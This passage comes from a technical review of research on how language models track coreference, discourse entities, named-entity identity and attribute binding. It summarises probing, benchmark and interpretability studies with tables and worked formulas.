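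Benchmarks also rank the same models differently. Porada finds that recent language models outperform earlier systems in certain domains and on certain types of coreference, but often fail after slight changes to the test that should not trouble a person.

Both 2019 studies trained their probes on OntoNotes labels, so their results depend partly on OntoNotes' annotation rules. Another dataset could reasonably link "New York" to "a large city" where OntoNotes does not. A probe can therefore lose points for finding a link that the model represents, or gain points by learning an annotation rule that the model never needed in pretraining.

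## Whether the models encode reference or only grammatical agreement

A probe can match the OntoNotes labels well and still depend mostly on grammar. A model can link "she" to "Anna Keller" because both are feminine and singular, without representing that they are the same person. In most texts this makes little difference, since writers tend to avoid pronouns that could refer to either of two people. To separate grammar from reference, researchers need sentences in which agreement leaves more than one candidate. Here are two invented examples:

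> Anna phoned Clara because she needed advice.
>
> Anna thanked Clara because she had given good advice.

"She" refers to Anna in the first sentence and Clara in the second. Gender, number, distance and grammatical role are the same in both, so a rule that uses only these features can't resolve both pronouns correctly.

### Pronouns with competitors

In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) expected to find that language models learn the grammar of pronouns but not their reference. They tested Transformer-XL, a transformer with 151 million parameters, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with 126 million. Both were trained on the same text to predict the next word.

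For each pronoun in the written parts of OntoNotes, the probe received the last-layer vectors of the pronoun and of the 60 tokens before it, and had to point to the antecedent. Any token from an earlier mention of the same entity counted as correct. The probe first transforms every vector *h*ᵢ into

*o*ᵢ = ReLU(*Wh*ᵢ + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then scores each earlier token by multiplying its new vector with the pronoun's, number by number, and adding up the results. The token with the highest score is the answer.

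The researchers swapped the usual training and test texts, which left 4,949 pronouns for training and 45,665 for testing. A probe trained on so few examples is less likely to learn rules that the language model doesn't already represent.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Previous annotated mention | 56.1% |
| Closest earlier token identical to the pronoun | 61.3% |
| LSTM, most similar vector, no probe | 41.7% |
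| Transformer-XL, most similar vector, no probe | 48.5% |
| LSTM with probe | 64.8% |
| Transformer-XL with probe | 75.9% |

The LSTM and Transformer-XL both beat the best simple rule, though the LSTM did so only slightly. Their choices also follow grammatical agreement closely. When the Transformer-XL probe linked a singular pronoun to a noun phrase, the phrase was singular 98.7% of the time. When it linked a plural pronoun, the phrase was plural 72.5% of the time, partly because English allows "they" for a singular noun such as "the audience".

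Grouping the test pronouns by their competitors gives a more informative result. Competitors are pronouns in the same window that refer to someone or something else. The last column gives the accuracy of picking one of the window's pronouns at random.

| Competing pronouns in the window | Share of test pronouns | LSTM | Transformer-XL | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 100% |
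| At least one | 74.1% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| One with the same number | 37.2% | 55.7% | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| The same pronoun | 10.3% | 39.7% | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| One with the same gender | 4.8% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 15.7% |

Transformer-XL's score drops only eight points with competitors in general, but 33 points with competitors of the same gender. Much of its success with pronouns therefore depends on agreement. Still, its score of 48.6% with same-gender competitors is about three times the random score, so the vectors contain some useful information besides gender.

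The probe may be using distance or grammatical role rather than reference. Picking a pronoun at random is a weak comparison because it ignores both. Sorodoc and colleagues don't report how well a simple rule, such as "choose the nearest pronoun of the right gender", does on these cases.

### Pairs of identical pronouns

Their second probe removes agreement altogether by comparing two occurrences of the same pronoun, such as two uses of "she" in one document. A linear layer turns each pronoun's vector into a new one of 400 numbers. Training makes the new vectors similar when the pronouns corefer and dissimilar when they don't, by minimising

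*L* = 1 − cos(*o*ₓ, *o*ᵧ) + cos(*o*ₓ′, *o*ᵧ′).

Here *x* and *y* come from the same coreference chain, *x*′ and *y*′ come from different chains, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

At the same distance in the text, coreferring pairs were consistently more similar than pairs that did not corefer. The difference was larger for Transformer-XL than for the LSTM. Neither word form nor distance can explain the higher similarity of coreferring pairs, so this is better evidence of reference than the first probe's results.

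However, similarity fell quickly with distance. Two nearby uses of "she" for different women were on average more alike than two distant uses for the same woman. To find out whether the vectors could separate whole chains anyway, the researchers computed a silhouette score for each pronoun:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance between its vector and those of its own chain, and *b* the average distance to the closest other chain. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.2. Researchers usually treat an average below 0.25 as no real grouping. Transformer-XL averaged 0.03 over all documents, and 0.01 over those in which two chains shared a pronoun.

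The vectors differ slightly between entities within a passage, but nothing in them reliably identifies an entity across a document. Sorodoc and colleagues suggest that the local difference arises because mentions of the same entity occur in similar contexts. If a passage is about a woman's studies, each "she" in it will have words about studying nearby. A vector that reflects those words can help identify who "she" refers to, even if it doesn't represent the woman herself.

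An entity memory would supply the stable label missing here. But the null result doesn't show that a transformer needs one, because a transformer can attend to earlier mentions when necessary and doesn't have to copy an identity into every pronoun. The study also used only the last layer, which is the most specialised for predicting the next word.

### New and already mentioned entities

To keep track of entities, a reader has to notice whether a mention introduces a new entity or refers to an earlier one. Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, tested whether Transformer-XL's vectors contain this information. They used the ARRAU corpus, which, unlike OntoNotes, includes entities mentioned only once. One version of their probe received only the mention's vectors, while another could also attend to the text before it. The baseline used fastText, which gives each word one static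 vector.

| Input to the probe (accuracy in %) | Main word of the mention | Whole mention |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answering "new") | 58 | 60 |
| None (pronouns and phrases with "the" are old) | 65 | 71 |
| fastText, mention only | 73 | 78 |
| fastText, with earlier text | 76 | 82 |
| Transformer-XL, mention only | 87 | 85 |
| Transformer-XL, with earlier text | 87 | 87 |

The best F1 scores were 0.89 for new entities and 0.84 for old ones. Access to the earlier text barely improved the results for Transformer-XL, so the mention's own vectors already contained most of the relevant information.

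The comparison on main words exaggerates the benefit of context. In "the gene", the contextual vector for "gene" can reflect the word "the", which often marks an old entity, whereas the static vector can't. When whole mentions are compared, both representations include "the", and the gain is seven points instead of fourteen. The task is also easier than coreference. If the noun "gene" occurred earlier, "the gene" is probably old, and a model can classify it as old without identifying which of several genes the writer means.

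A second probe, which had to find the mentions as well as label them, did much worse. For whole mentions, it reached an average F1 of 0.66 with an extra recurrent layer and 0.51 without, while a rule based on parts of speech scored 0.67. The better version scored 0.78 for main words alone, so deciding where a mention begins and ends was much of the difficulty.

In what linguists call bridging, a mention introduces a new entity that readers understand only through an earlier one. If an article about Poland later mentions "the economy", it means Poland's economy. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, turned 622 such cases into a fill-in test, in which the model completes a phrase like "the economy of" with one of the earlier mentions. Their best setup chose correctly 28.05% of the time without training on the task, compared with 50.08% for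 the best specialised system of the time. In a separate analysis, BERT's attention heads linked closely related pairs such as house and basement easily, but had difficulty with pairs whose connection depended on the particular text. This seems to reflect general knowledge of which things are related more than a record of the entities in the text.

### Sentences that introduce no entity

"Arthur doesn't own a dog" mentions a dog but doesn't introduce one that later sentences can refer to. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 are sensitive to this. Grammatical agreement can't distinguish the cases, since "it" agrees with "a dog" whether or not Arthur owns one. The study measured what the models predict and write, whereas the probing studies examined their vectors.

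The first experiment compares two continuations. "It has a red collar" needs a dog, while "It is not a big deal" does not. For each context *C*, the researchers computed the share

*P*(*R* | *C*) / (*P*(*R* | *C*) + *P*(*N* | *C*)),

where *R* is the continuation that needs a dog and *N* the one that doesn't. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 after "John owns a dog", the share is 80%. If it gives them 0.001 and 0.003 after "John doesn't own a dog", the share is 25%. The model passes if the first share is higher.

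All the models passed almost every item with negation, "wants to" or "failed to". They were at chance on the contrast between "I know that" and "I doubt that", where people's answers were inconsistent too. But a model could pass without understanding the sentences if it had only learned that negated sentences often precede phrases like "it's not a big deal".

The second experiment rules out this shortcut by putting two nouns in one sentence, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence can begin "The dog follows him", but not "The cat follows him". The researchers also reversed the roles with continuations such as "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else", which make sense only for the animal he doesn't own. People got nearly everything right. GPT-3 was above chance throughout but well below people, and most of the GPT-2 models were at or near chance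 on the reversed continuations.

The models also failed in a more basic way, sometimes preferring the same noun even when the order of the nouns and the negation changed. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four versions of an item for 52.3% of items, compared with only 7% for GPT-3.

The models also made these errors in text they generated. Given a prompt in which Chris failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 continued with "The bag is not stuffed". Across all prompts, 21.1% of GPT-3's references were to things the text had not introduced, and 52.3% were to things it had. For the largest GPT-2 model, the figures were 22.3% and 43.8%.

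Schuster and Linzen doubted that more training data alone would solve the problem, and suggested explicit entity memories as one possible remedy. Their results give less reason for pessimism, because larger models did better and were much more consistent. The results also don't show that a memory would help. GPT-3 may have had trouble interpreting "doesn't" and "failed to", and a model that misread the sentence would still store a nonexistent bag in its memory.

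### Clear and ambiguous pronouns in larger models

Larger models can resolve many pronouns even when grammatical agreement doesn't identify the referent. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORRECT-DETECT*, used 1,930 sentences about two people of the same gender. In about half, the meaning favours one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". In the others, either person would make sense. A good reader should choose the favoured person in the first kind and recognise the ambiguity in the second.

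| | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguity recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "ambiguous" allowed, step-by-step reasoning | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, "ambiguous" allowed | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, first asked if context resolves the ambiguity | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3, "ambiguous" allowed | 41.6% | 73.2% |

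When asked a plain question, the models are right on about nine in ten clear sentences, which is good evidence that their behaviour goes beyond grammatical agreement. But they usually name someone even when the sentence is ambiguous. When the prompt mentions ambiguity, they also report it in clear sentences. No model did well on both clear and ambiguous sentences in any of the tests.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks in the table. People answered on a five-point scale, and an answer such as "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as recognising ambiguity for an ambiguous one. Most of the prompts for the models offered only a name or "ambiguous" as answers. When only "definitely" answers counted as correct, people were right on 50.9% of the clear sentences. The clear sentences are also not strictly unambiguous, since a different context could change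 who "he" refers to.

Gender affected accuracy even though it could not help identify anyone. When the models answered on the five-point scale, GPT-4o scored 52.3% on clear sentences about men and 34.9% on clear sentences about women. Llama 3.1 scored 47.9% and 29.3%, while people scored 52.9% and 49.1%. A model that only worked out which person the sentence was about should not show this gap.

*Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) found that models' answers about ambiguity depend on the form of the question. For example, if someone asks you to couple an engine to a boxcar and send "it" to another town, "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they form together. When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, the models correctly classified all of the ambiguous sentences and 97.7% of the unambiguous ones. But when asked what "it" referred to, they almost never chose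 the option that allowed for any of the objects. The models could evidently tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but they did not use this ability when picking a referent.

### Links and shortcuts inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show why a model chose a pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examines this with texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer then goes by "she", and the model has to supply the next pronoun for the technician. English grammar doesn't give "technician" a gender, so the right answer depends on the link made in the text. The model could instead copy the most recent pronoun ("she") or follow the stereotype ("he"). In an earlier study with such texts, adding one sentence about a second person lowered models' accuracy by 34%, while people made virtually no errors.

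The researchers looked for directions in a model's vectors that correspond to the link and to each shortcut. To test a direction, they copied that part of the vector from one text to another and checked whether the predicted pronoun changed accordingly. They found all three directions in each of the six models they tested this way, though the directions for the link and the stereotype overlapped.

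They then fitted a simple formula that combines the three to predict the pronoun probabilities of ten models under such transplants. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, it scored between 0.915 and 0.995. Leaving out both shortcuts usually worsened the fit most. Leaving out the link made little difference, and for OLMo-2-13B it improved the fit from 0.953 to 0.975. On these texts, the models therefore behaved mostly as if following recency and stereotype.

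In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single attention head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 examples. The researchers interpret this as competition between two mechanisms, in which the correct pronoun was available but the copied one overrode it. If they are right, the model makes some pronoun errors despite having the information it needs to avoid them.

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* provides more positive evidence that models encode reference. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them". If "sister" becomes "bike", "her" is much more natural, although "Mary and her bike" is also grammatically plural. The models tested were less likely to use a plural pronoun when the two entities were of different kinds. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people.

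Transplanting activations from the "bike" text into the "sister" text made "them" less likely, and the researchers traced the effect in Qwen3-1.7B to a small group of attention heads. In one head, "he" attends to "John", "her" to "Mary", and "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". The model therefore groups entities using more than grammatical number. Part of this must be general knowledge about what people wave at. The researchers are also unsure whether these heads serve only coreference.

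### Winograd-style problems and standard coreference

Sentences like the one about the council and the demonstrators are called Winograd problems, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In edge probing, a classifier trained on BERT-large's frozen vectors barely beat chance on pronouns of this kind. Large language models that answer such problems directly do well, but high scores may overstate what they understand. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems from 2019, and found that models did worse on the new versions. Hardly any of the test sentences turned up in the pretraining data, so the researchers concluded that something other than memorisation helps the models with the original wording, and that WinoGrande overstates their reasoning ability. Rewording can also make a sentence harder, and the models tested are older than those of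 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how large the problem is now.

Scores on ordinary coreference resolution depend heavily on how much information about mentions the input provides. In *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on OntoNotes. Both models scored about 95 when every mention was marked in the text. Llama scored between 83 and 85 when it answered questions about one mention at a time, without marks in the text. Marking mentions makes OntoNotes unusually easy because the dataset has no singletons, so every marked mention corefers with at least one other. On three smaller datasets, the same marked format gave scores from 73 to 88.

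The broadest recent comparison is an annual competition in multilingual coreference resolution, where systems have to find the mentions themselves. The 2026 edition covered 27 datasets in 19 languages, and specialised systems kept their lead over large language models (Novák and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*). The winner, CorPipe, finished 2.8 points ahead of the entries based on language models and 9.5 points ahead of the other specialised systems (Straka, 2026, *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*). The best language model entry came third overall, with an average F1 of 74.32. It was a version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned first on all the languages together and then on each dataset (*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, 2026).

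CorPipe is itself a pretrained network fine-tuned for coreference, so its lead is not evidence against pretraining. The results do not show how much either system had learned about coreference before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also teaches each dataset's annotation rules.

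## Whether models can tell which named entity a name refers to

A model can link "Paris" to a later mention of "the city" in the same article and still not distinguish the French capital from the town in Texas. A type label doesn't help, because both are places. The 2019 case against pretrained models did not establish whether they can make this distinction, because Liu and colleagues tested only whether a probe could find names and label their types.

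Names are difficult in two ways, which *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calls ambiguity and variability. A name is ambiguous if it can refer to several entities, as "Oxford" can refer to the English city, its university, a parliamentary constituency or a town in Mississippi. Variability means that one entity has several names, as when writers call the same rugby team "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". A model that relied on spelling alone would treat all the Oxfords as one entity and the rugby team as two.

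### Early tests of ELMo and BERT

*EntEval* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2019) is a set of entity tests for frozen vectors, and most of the tests use a linear classifier. In the main test of identity, the classifier chooses which of up to 30 Wikipedia candidates a name in a sentence refers to. For a sports headline that ends "CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT", the right answer is the national football team, and the wrong ones include the country, the basketball team and porcelain.

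The classifier receives a vector for the name in context and one for the candidate, along with their product and absolute difference. Its probability for each candidate is added to a prior, which is how often the name refers to that candidate in general. The prior alone is right 58.2% of the time. When candidates are represented by their names, ELMo reaches 71.2% and BERT-large 74.8%, which is about 40% fewer errors than the prior alone for BERT-large. Some of the improvement may come from matching topics, since the candidate "China PR national football team" fits a sentence about soccer regardless of which teams are playing.

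In a second disambiguation test, the model must choose which of four rare entities fills a blank in a document. BERT-large chooses correctly 48.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The table gives the combined score for the two tests, along with results on types and coreference.

| Vectors | Fine-grained types (F1) | Coreference (accuracy) | Disambiguation (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
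| GloVe | 10.3 | 71.9 | 41.2 |
| ELMo | 35.6 | 80.2 | 51.6 |
| BERT-base | 32.0 | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 79.1 | 54.3 |

GloVe scores 41.2 on disambiguation, about what a system would get by following the prior on one test and guessing on the other, so static vectors contribute almost nothing. The type test has 10,331 labels, and the correct ones depend on context. For example, in a sentence about donations to fight malaria, Bill Gates is a philanthropist, not an inventor. Contextual vectors triple GloVe's score on the type test, but their scores are still low.

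Broscheit (2020), in *Investigating Entity Knowledge in BERT with Simple Neural End-To-End Entity Linking*, went further and removed the list of candidates. For every token, a classifier on top of BERT-base chooses among the 700,000 most frequent entities in Wikipedia or answers that the token names none of them. The probability of entity *j* for a token with contextual vector *c* is

σ(*E*ⱼ · *c*),

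where *E*ⱼ is a learned vector for that entity. Links in Wikipedia articles supplied the training labels.

Broscheit compared three versions of a BERT-based classifier on AIDA, a set of news stories in which people have linked the names to Wikipedia. The version trained only on the AIDA training texts had an F1 of 49.6. Training on Wikipedia first raised F1 to 64.7 when BERT was frozen during that stage, and to 74.8 when BERT was trained too. A second set-up with longer passages and 500,000 entities raised the last two scores to 67.8 and 79.3. The best earlier system scored 82.4.

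Broscheit attributes the 15-point difference between the first two versions to knowledge that plain BERT already had. This probably gives BERT too much credit, because the classifier was trained on 8.8 million passages and could have learned which entity each name usually refers to. A version trained on BERT's context-free vectors would have measured this effect, but the study doesn't include one. Training BERT itself added another 10 to 12 points, which shows that ordinary pretraining had left many entities hard to tell apart. In a sample of 100 errors, 57 were names that the system had not linked to anything, often names of infrequent entities.

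### Guessing facts from the look of a name

A model can also seem to identify a person when its answer is based only on how the name sounds. BERT correctly completes "The native language of Jean Marais is" with "French", but for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answers "Italian". *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) uses these examples to question BERT's scores on LAMA, a set of fill-in questions about facts.

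Two filters removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. The first removed questions whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The second used BERT to predict which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large |
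|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2% | 23.0% |

BERT-base loses nearly a third of its score, most of it to the simple filter. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a stored vector for the entity in place of its name, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted questions were therefore probably easier mainly for a model given the name, rather than easier in general. BERT still answers a fifth of the remaining questions correctly, so it must have learned some facts about particular entities.

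### Grouping mentions by their hidden states

Sakata and colleagues tested more directly whether models can identify entities, by checking whether a model's vectors for the same entity lie close together. They tested GPT-2, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on sentences from ZELDA, a collection in which names are linked to Wikipedia. They kept only entities with at least five mentions, which left 7,877 entities and about 165,000 sentences.

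All five models process text from left to right, so the researchers gave each model the sentence twice and took the vector of the name's last token from the second copy, which can reflect the whole sentence. They averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions to get a centre, then assigned every mention in the data to the nearest centre.

Suppose the country of Georgia has 10 mentions. Nine of them are nearest to the country's centre, along with 3 mentions of the US state. The share of this group that refers to the country, called purity, is 9/12, or 75%. The share of the country's mentions in the group, called inverse purity, is 9/10, or 90%. Combining the two as one would precision and recall gives an F1 of about 82%.

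This measure is unreliable when the vectors are long. Each mention pulls its entity's centre towards itself, and with 4,096 numbers per vector this is enough to give random vectors a score of 0.99. Sakata and colleagues therefore compressed all vectors to 20 numbers, after which random vectors scored 0.01 and Llama 2 7B still scored 0.91. Llama 2 7B scored 0.51 with 5 numbers, 0.80 with 10, and 0.94 with 50. A small part of the vector is thus enough to separate almost 8,000 entities. However, the compression method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups, so the result doesn't show that the model itself relies on those 20 directions.

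On the full data, FastText's static vectors scored 0.85, the same as GPT-2. Most names in ordinary text evidently have one usual bearer and one usual form, and spelling is enough for them. The difference appears on hard names, so the researchers measured difficulty too. The ambiguity of a name is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity *i*. In their data "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford", with uses divided 26, 13, 6 and 6 among four entities, has an entropy of about 1.20. For variability, they counted how many letters one would have to change to turn one of an entity's names into another, divided by the length of the longer name, and averaged this over all pairs.

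They then plotted F1 against difficulty and took the area under the curve, which is roughly an average that gives easy and hard names equal weight. The table shows each language model's best layer.

| Vectors | Ambiguity | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Random, new for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random, fixed for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
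| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The larger models do well on both ambiguity and variability. Random vectors score 0.67 on ambiguity only because every mention gets a new vector, which happens to keep different Oxfords apart. The models' advantage on ambiguity is therefore smaller than a comparison with FastText suggests. On variability, GPT-2 is only slightly better than FastText, so most of the ability to group different names for the same entity appears in the larger models. Even these models have trouble when an entity's names share few letters. F1 for Llama 2 7B fell to 0.5 on cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

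Information about an entity's identity appears in the early layers of Llama 2 7B. The variability score rises from 0.29 at the input to 0.82 at layer 7 of 32, and the ambiguity score rises from 0.38 to 0.87 at layer 8. The ambiguity score then stays high, but the variability score falls to 0.64 at the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that later layers shift toward predicting the next word, much as Liu and colleagues had suggested for ELMo. A study of only the last layer would underestimate how much information the model encodes about which entity a name refers to.

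Two further experiments connect the vectors to the models' answers. In the first, Llama 2 7B completed sentences about when and where organisations were founded or based, using several names for each organisation. When an organisation's names were similar to each other, an average of 71% of the answers agreed with the most common one, compared with 39% when the names were dissimilar (20 organisations in each group). Less familiar names could explain part of this gap. In the second, the researchers transplanted a name's vector into a question that asked Llama 2 13B which of two similar entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, the name referred to. With vectors from early layers, the model was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on entities whose vectors formed cleaner groups, but the correlation was only 0.18.

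None of the baselines used the words around the name, so the results might reflect the topic of the sentence rather than which entity the name refers to. Sentences about the country of Georgia have different topics from sentences about the US state, and a vector that encoded only the topic would also separate them. Sorodoc and colleagues had raised the same possibility for pronouns. A baseline that averaged static vectors over the whole sentence would show how much of the result can be explained by topic.

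### Rebuilding a name from one vector

If a vector represents a particular entity, it should be possible to recover the entity's name from it. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried this with Pythia and Phi models. The names came from CoNLL-2003, the news stories that Liu and colleagues had used, and 87% of the test names had two or more tokens.

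The method first runs the model on a sentence and saves the vector for the last token of a name at one layer, for example "tower" in "Eiffel tower". It then feeds this vector back into the same model at the input, as if it were a word, together with a learned vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name. The generated text counts as correct only if it matches the original name exactly. The instruction vector is the only part that is trained, and it is the same for every name, so the method has little capacity to memorise names.

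| Input to the model | Names | Arbitrary three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The saved vector only | up to 65% | 9% |
| The saved vector and the original sentence | 93% | 19% |

The researchers conclude that models have specific mechanisms for handling entities. The low scores for arbitrary sequences support this, although names are also easier to guess from their endings. A fairer baseline is the context-free vector of the last token, from which Phi-2 rebuilds 33% of the names. It rebuilds 64% from its middle layers, so about half of those successes depend on information the network adds.

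Success depended more on how often a name occurs in a large body of training text than on how many tokens it has. Rare names were hard to rebuild from the vector alone, but the models could copy them reliably from the sentence. Morand and colleagues take this to mean that the models can handle entities they never saw in training. But the copying shows that a model can find where an unfamiliar name begins and ends, which it can do without any information about the entity the name refers to.

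Some of Phi-2's answers count as errors although the model found the right entity, such as "Yangon" for "Rangoon" and "John Major" for "Major". In other cases it gave a different person with a similar kind of name, such as "Lee Dong-kook" for "Kim Pan Keun" and "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini". A vector can evidently encode a person's likely nationality without identifying the person, which fits BERT's guess about Ceccaldi.

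A name's spelling and information about the entity it refers to also seem to be partly separate. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made it easier to reconstruct the name but harder to map a landmark to its country with a linear transformation. With the last token's vector, that transformation worked for 74% of test cases.

### Signals that a model recognises a name

Identifying an entity is of limited use if the model has learned nothing about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from a database and had Gemma 2 complete them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

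The researchers found the signals using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Across all four types of entity, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates a "known" direction, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activates an "unknown" one. The directions that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. The researchers found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

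Ferrando and colleagues found that changing these signals changed the model's answers. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Later attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and the "unknown" direction reduced that attention. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so chat training probably made use of signals that already existed.

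However, the researchers had added about twice the length of the model's own vector, and a push that strong may produce effects that never occur naturally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect and then repeated the intervention with values that the signals take on real questions. They copied the value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one and calculated

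(change in refusals after copying) / (natural difference in refusals).

If the model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% about known ones, and copying the signal raises the 10% to 15%, then copying reproduces 5 of the 50 percentage points, or 10% of the natural difference. For both published signals, copying reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. The test can detect an effect, since a control with a separate refusal direction produced one. Copying the "known" signal from a common name to a rare name for the same entity also did not make the answers more accurate.

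Recognition may be spread over more of the vector. Che and Li also tested the average difference between vectors for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this difference reproduced much of the behaviour, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had a stronger effect than adding it. The signals clearly track familiarity, but this evidence makes it doubtful that the published directions are the main mechanism determining whether a model answers.

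In newer models, too, recognising a name is separate from acting on it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked twelve models about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family tested, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, a probe could tell real names from invented ones before the model began its answer. In models adapted to Polish, the probe's score also correlated with the entity's Wikipedia page views, at 0.28 to 0.57. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

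For two of the Polish models, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36 after further pretraining on Polish text. This is fairly direct evidence that training on more text about a set of entities helps a model distinguish more finely how familiar they are, even without an entity memory. Yet only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer. Qwen3 14B nearly always answered and was right only 16% of the time even for the most-viewed tenth of the entities.

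### How far the 2019 claim about names survives

The 2019 claim was already doubtful for entity types at the time, because Tenney and colleagues' probe labelled names very accurately when given their positions in the text.

The claim about identity was reasonable for BERT but is mostly wrong for models from 2023 onwards, at least for entities that Wikipedia covers well. These models' vectors separate entities that share a name and bring together different names for the same entity, and a linear classifier can identify the entity from them with an F1 of about 0.9. This meets even the strict standard of 2019, that a simple model should be able to use the information. The claim still holds to some extent for rare entities and for entities whose names look nothing alike. Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions, so we can infer little from their scores about people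 as obscure as most of those in the news.

A model can, however, produce a fact about an entity without recognising the entity. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented entities, with questions such as which instrument a musician played. The models often made up an answer, and did so more for relations that a linear transformation of the name's vector can approximate, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The proposed reason is that such a transformation gives an answer for any name, real or not. This could also be why BERT answered "Italian" for Ceccaldi.

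Whether a model answers correctly is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows the entity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that familiarity separated known names from obscure real ones almost perfectly but was distinct from whether the answers were true. *Before the Word* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues in which models held more facts internally than they expressed in their answers.

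## How current models attach attributes to entities

A model can identify every entity in a text and still mix up what the text says about them. Take two short sentences:

> The square is red. The circle is blue.

The texts "The square is red. The circle is blue" and "The square is blue. The circle is red" contain the same words, so a model that represented only the two shapes and the two colours could not tell them apart. To answer a question about the square in the first text, the model also has to represent that "red" goes with "square" and "blue" with "circle". Representing these pairings is called binding. Facts learned in pretraining can't help, since a square can be any colour, so the model has to get the pairings from the text and keep them in its vectors.

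### Swapping vectors between two texts

Most of what researchers know about binding comes from interventions. A simple intervention requires a second text, such as "The star is green. The heart is pink."

1. Run the model on the first text and save the vectors for every token at every layer.
2. Do the same with the second text.
3. In the saved vectors of the first text, replace those for "red" with those for "green", and leave the rest alone.
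4. Ask what colour the square is, and let the model answer from the altered vectors.

If the model still answers "red", the replaced vectors did not affect the answer. If it answers "green", they contained the colour, and the model connected it with the square even though "green" originally described a star. If the vectors had recorded "colour of the star", the model would not have connected them with the square, so they must contain something that fits both texts, such as a mark for "first pair".

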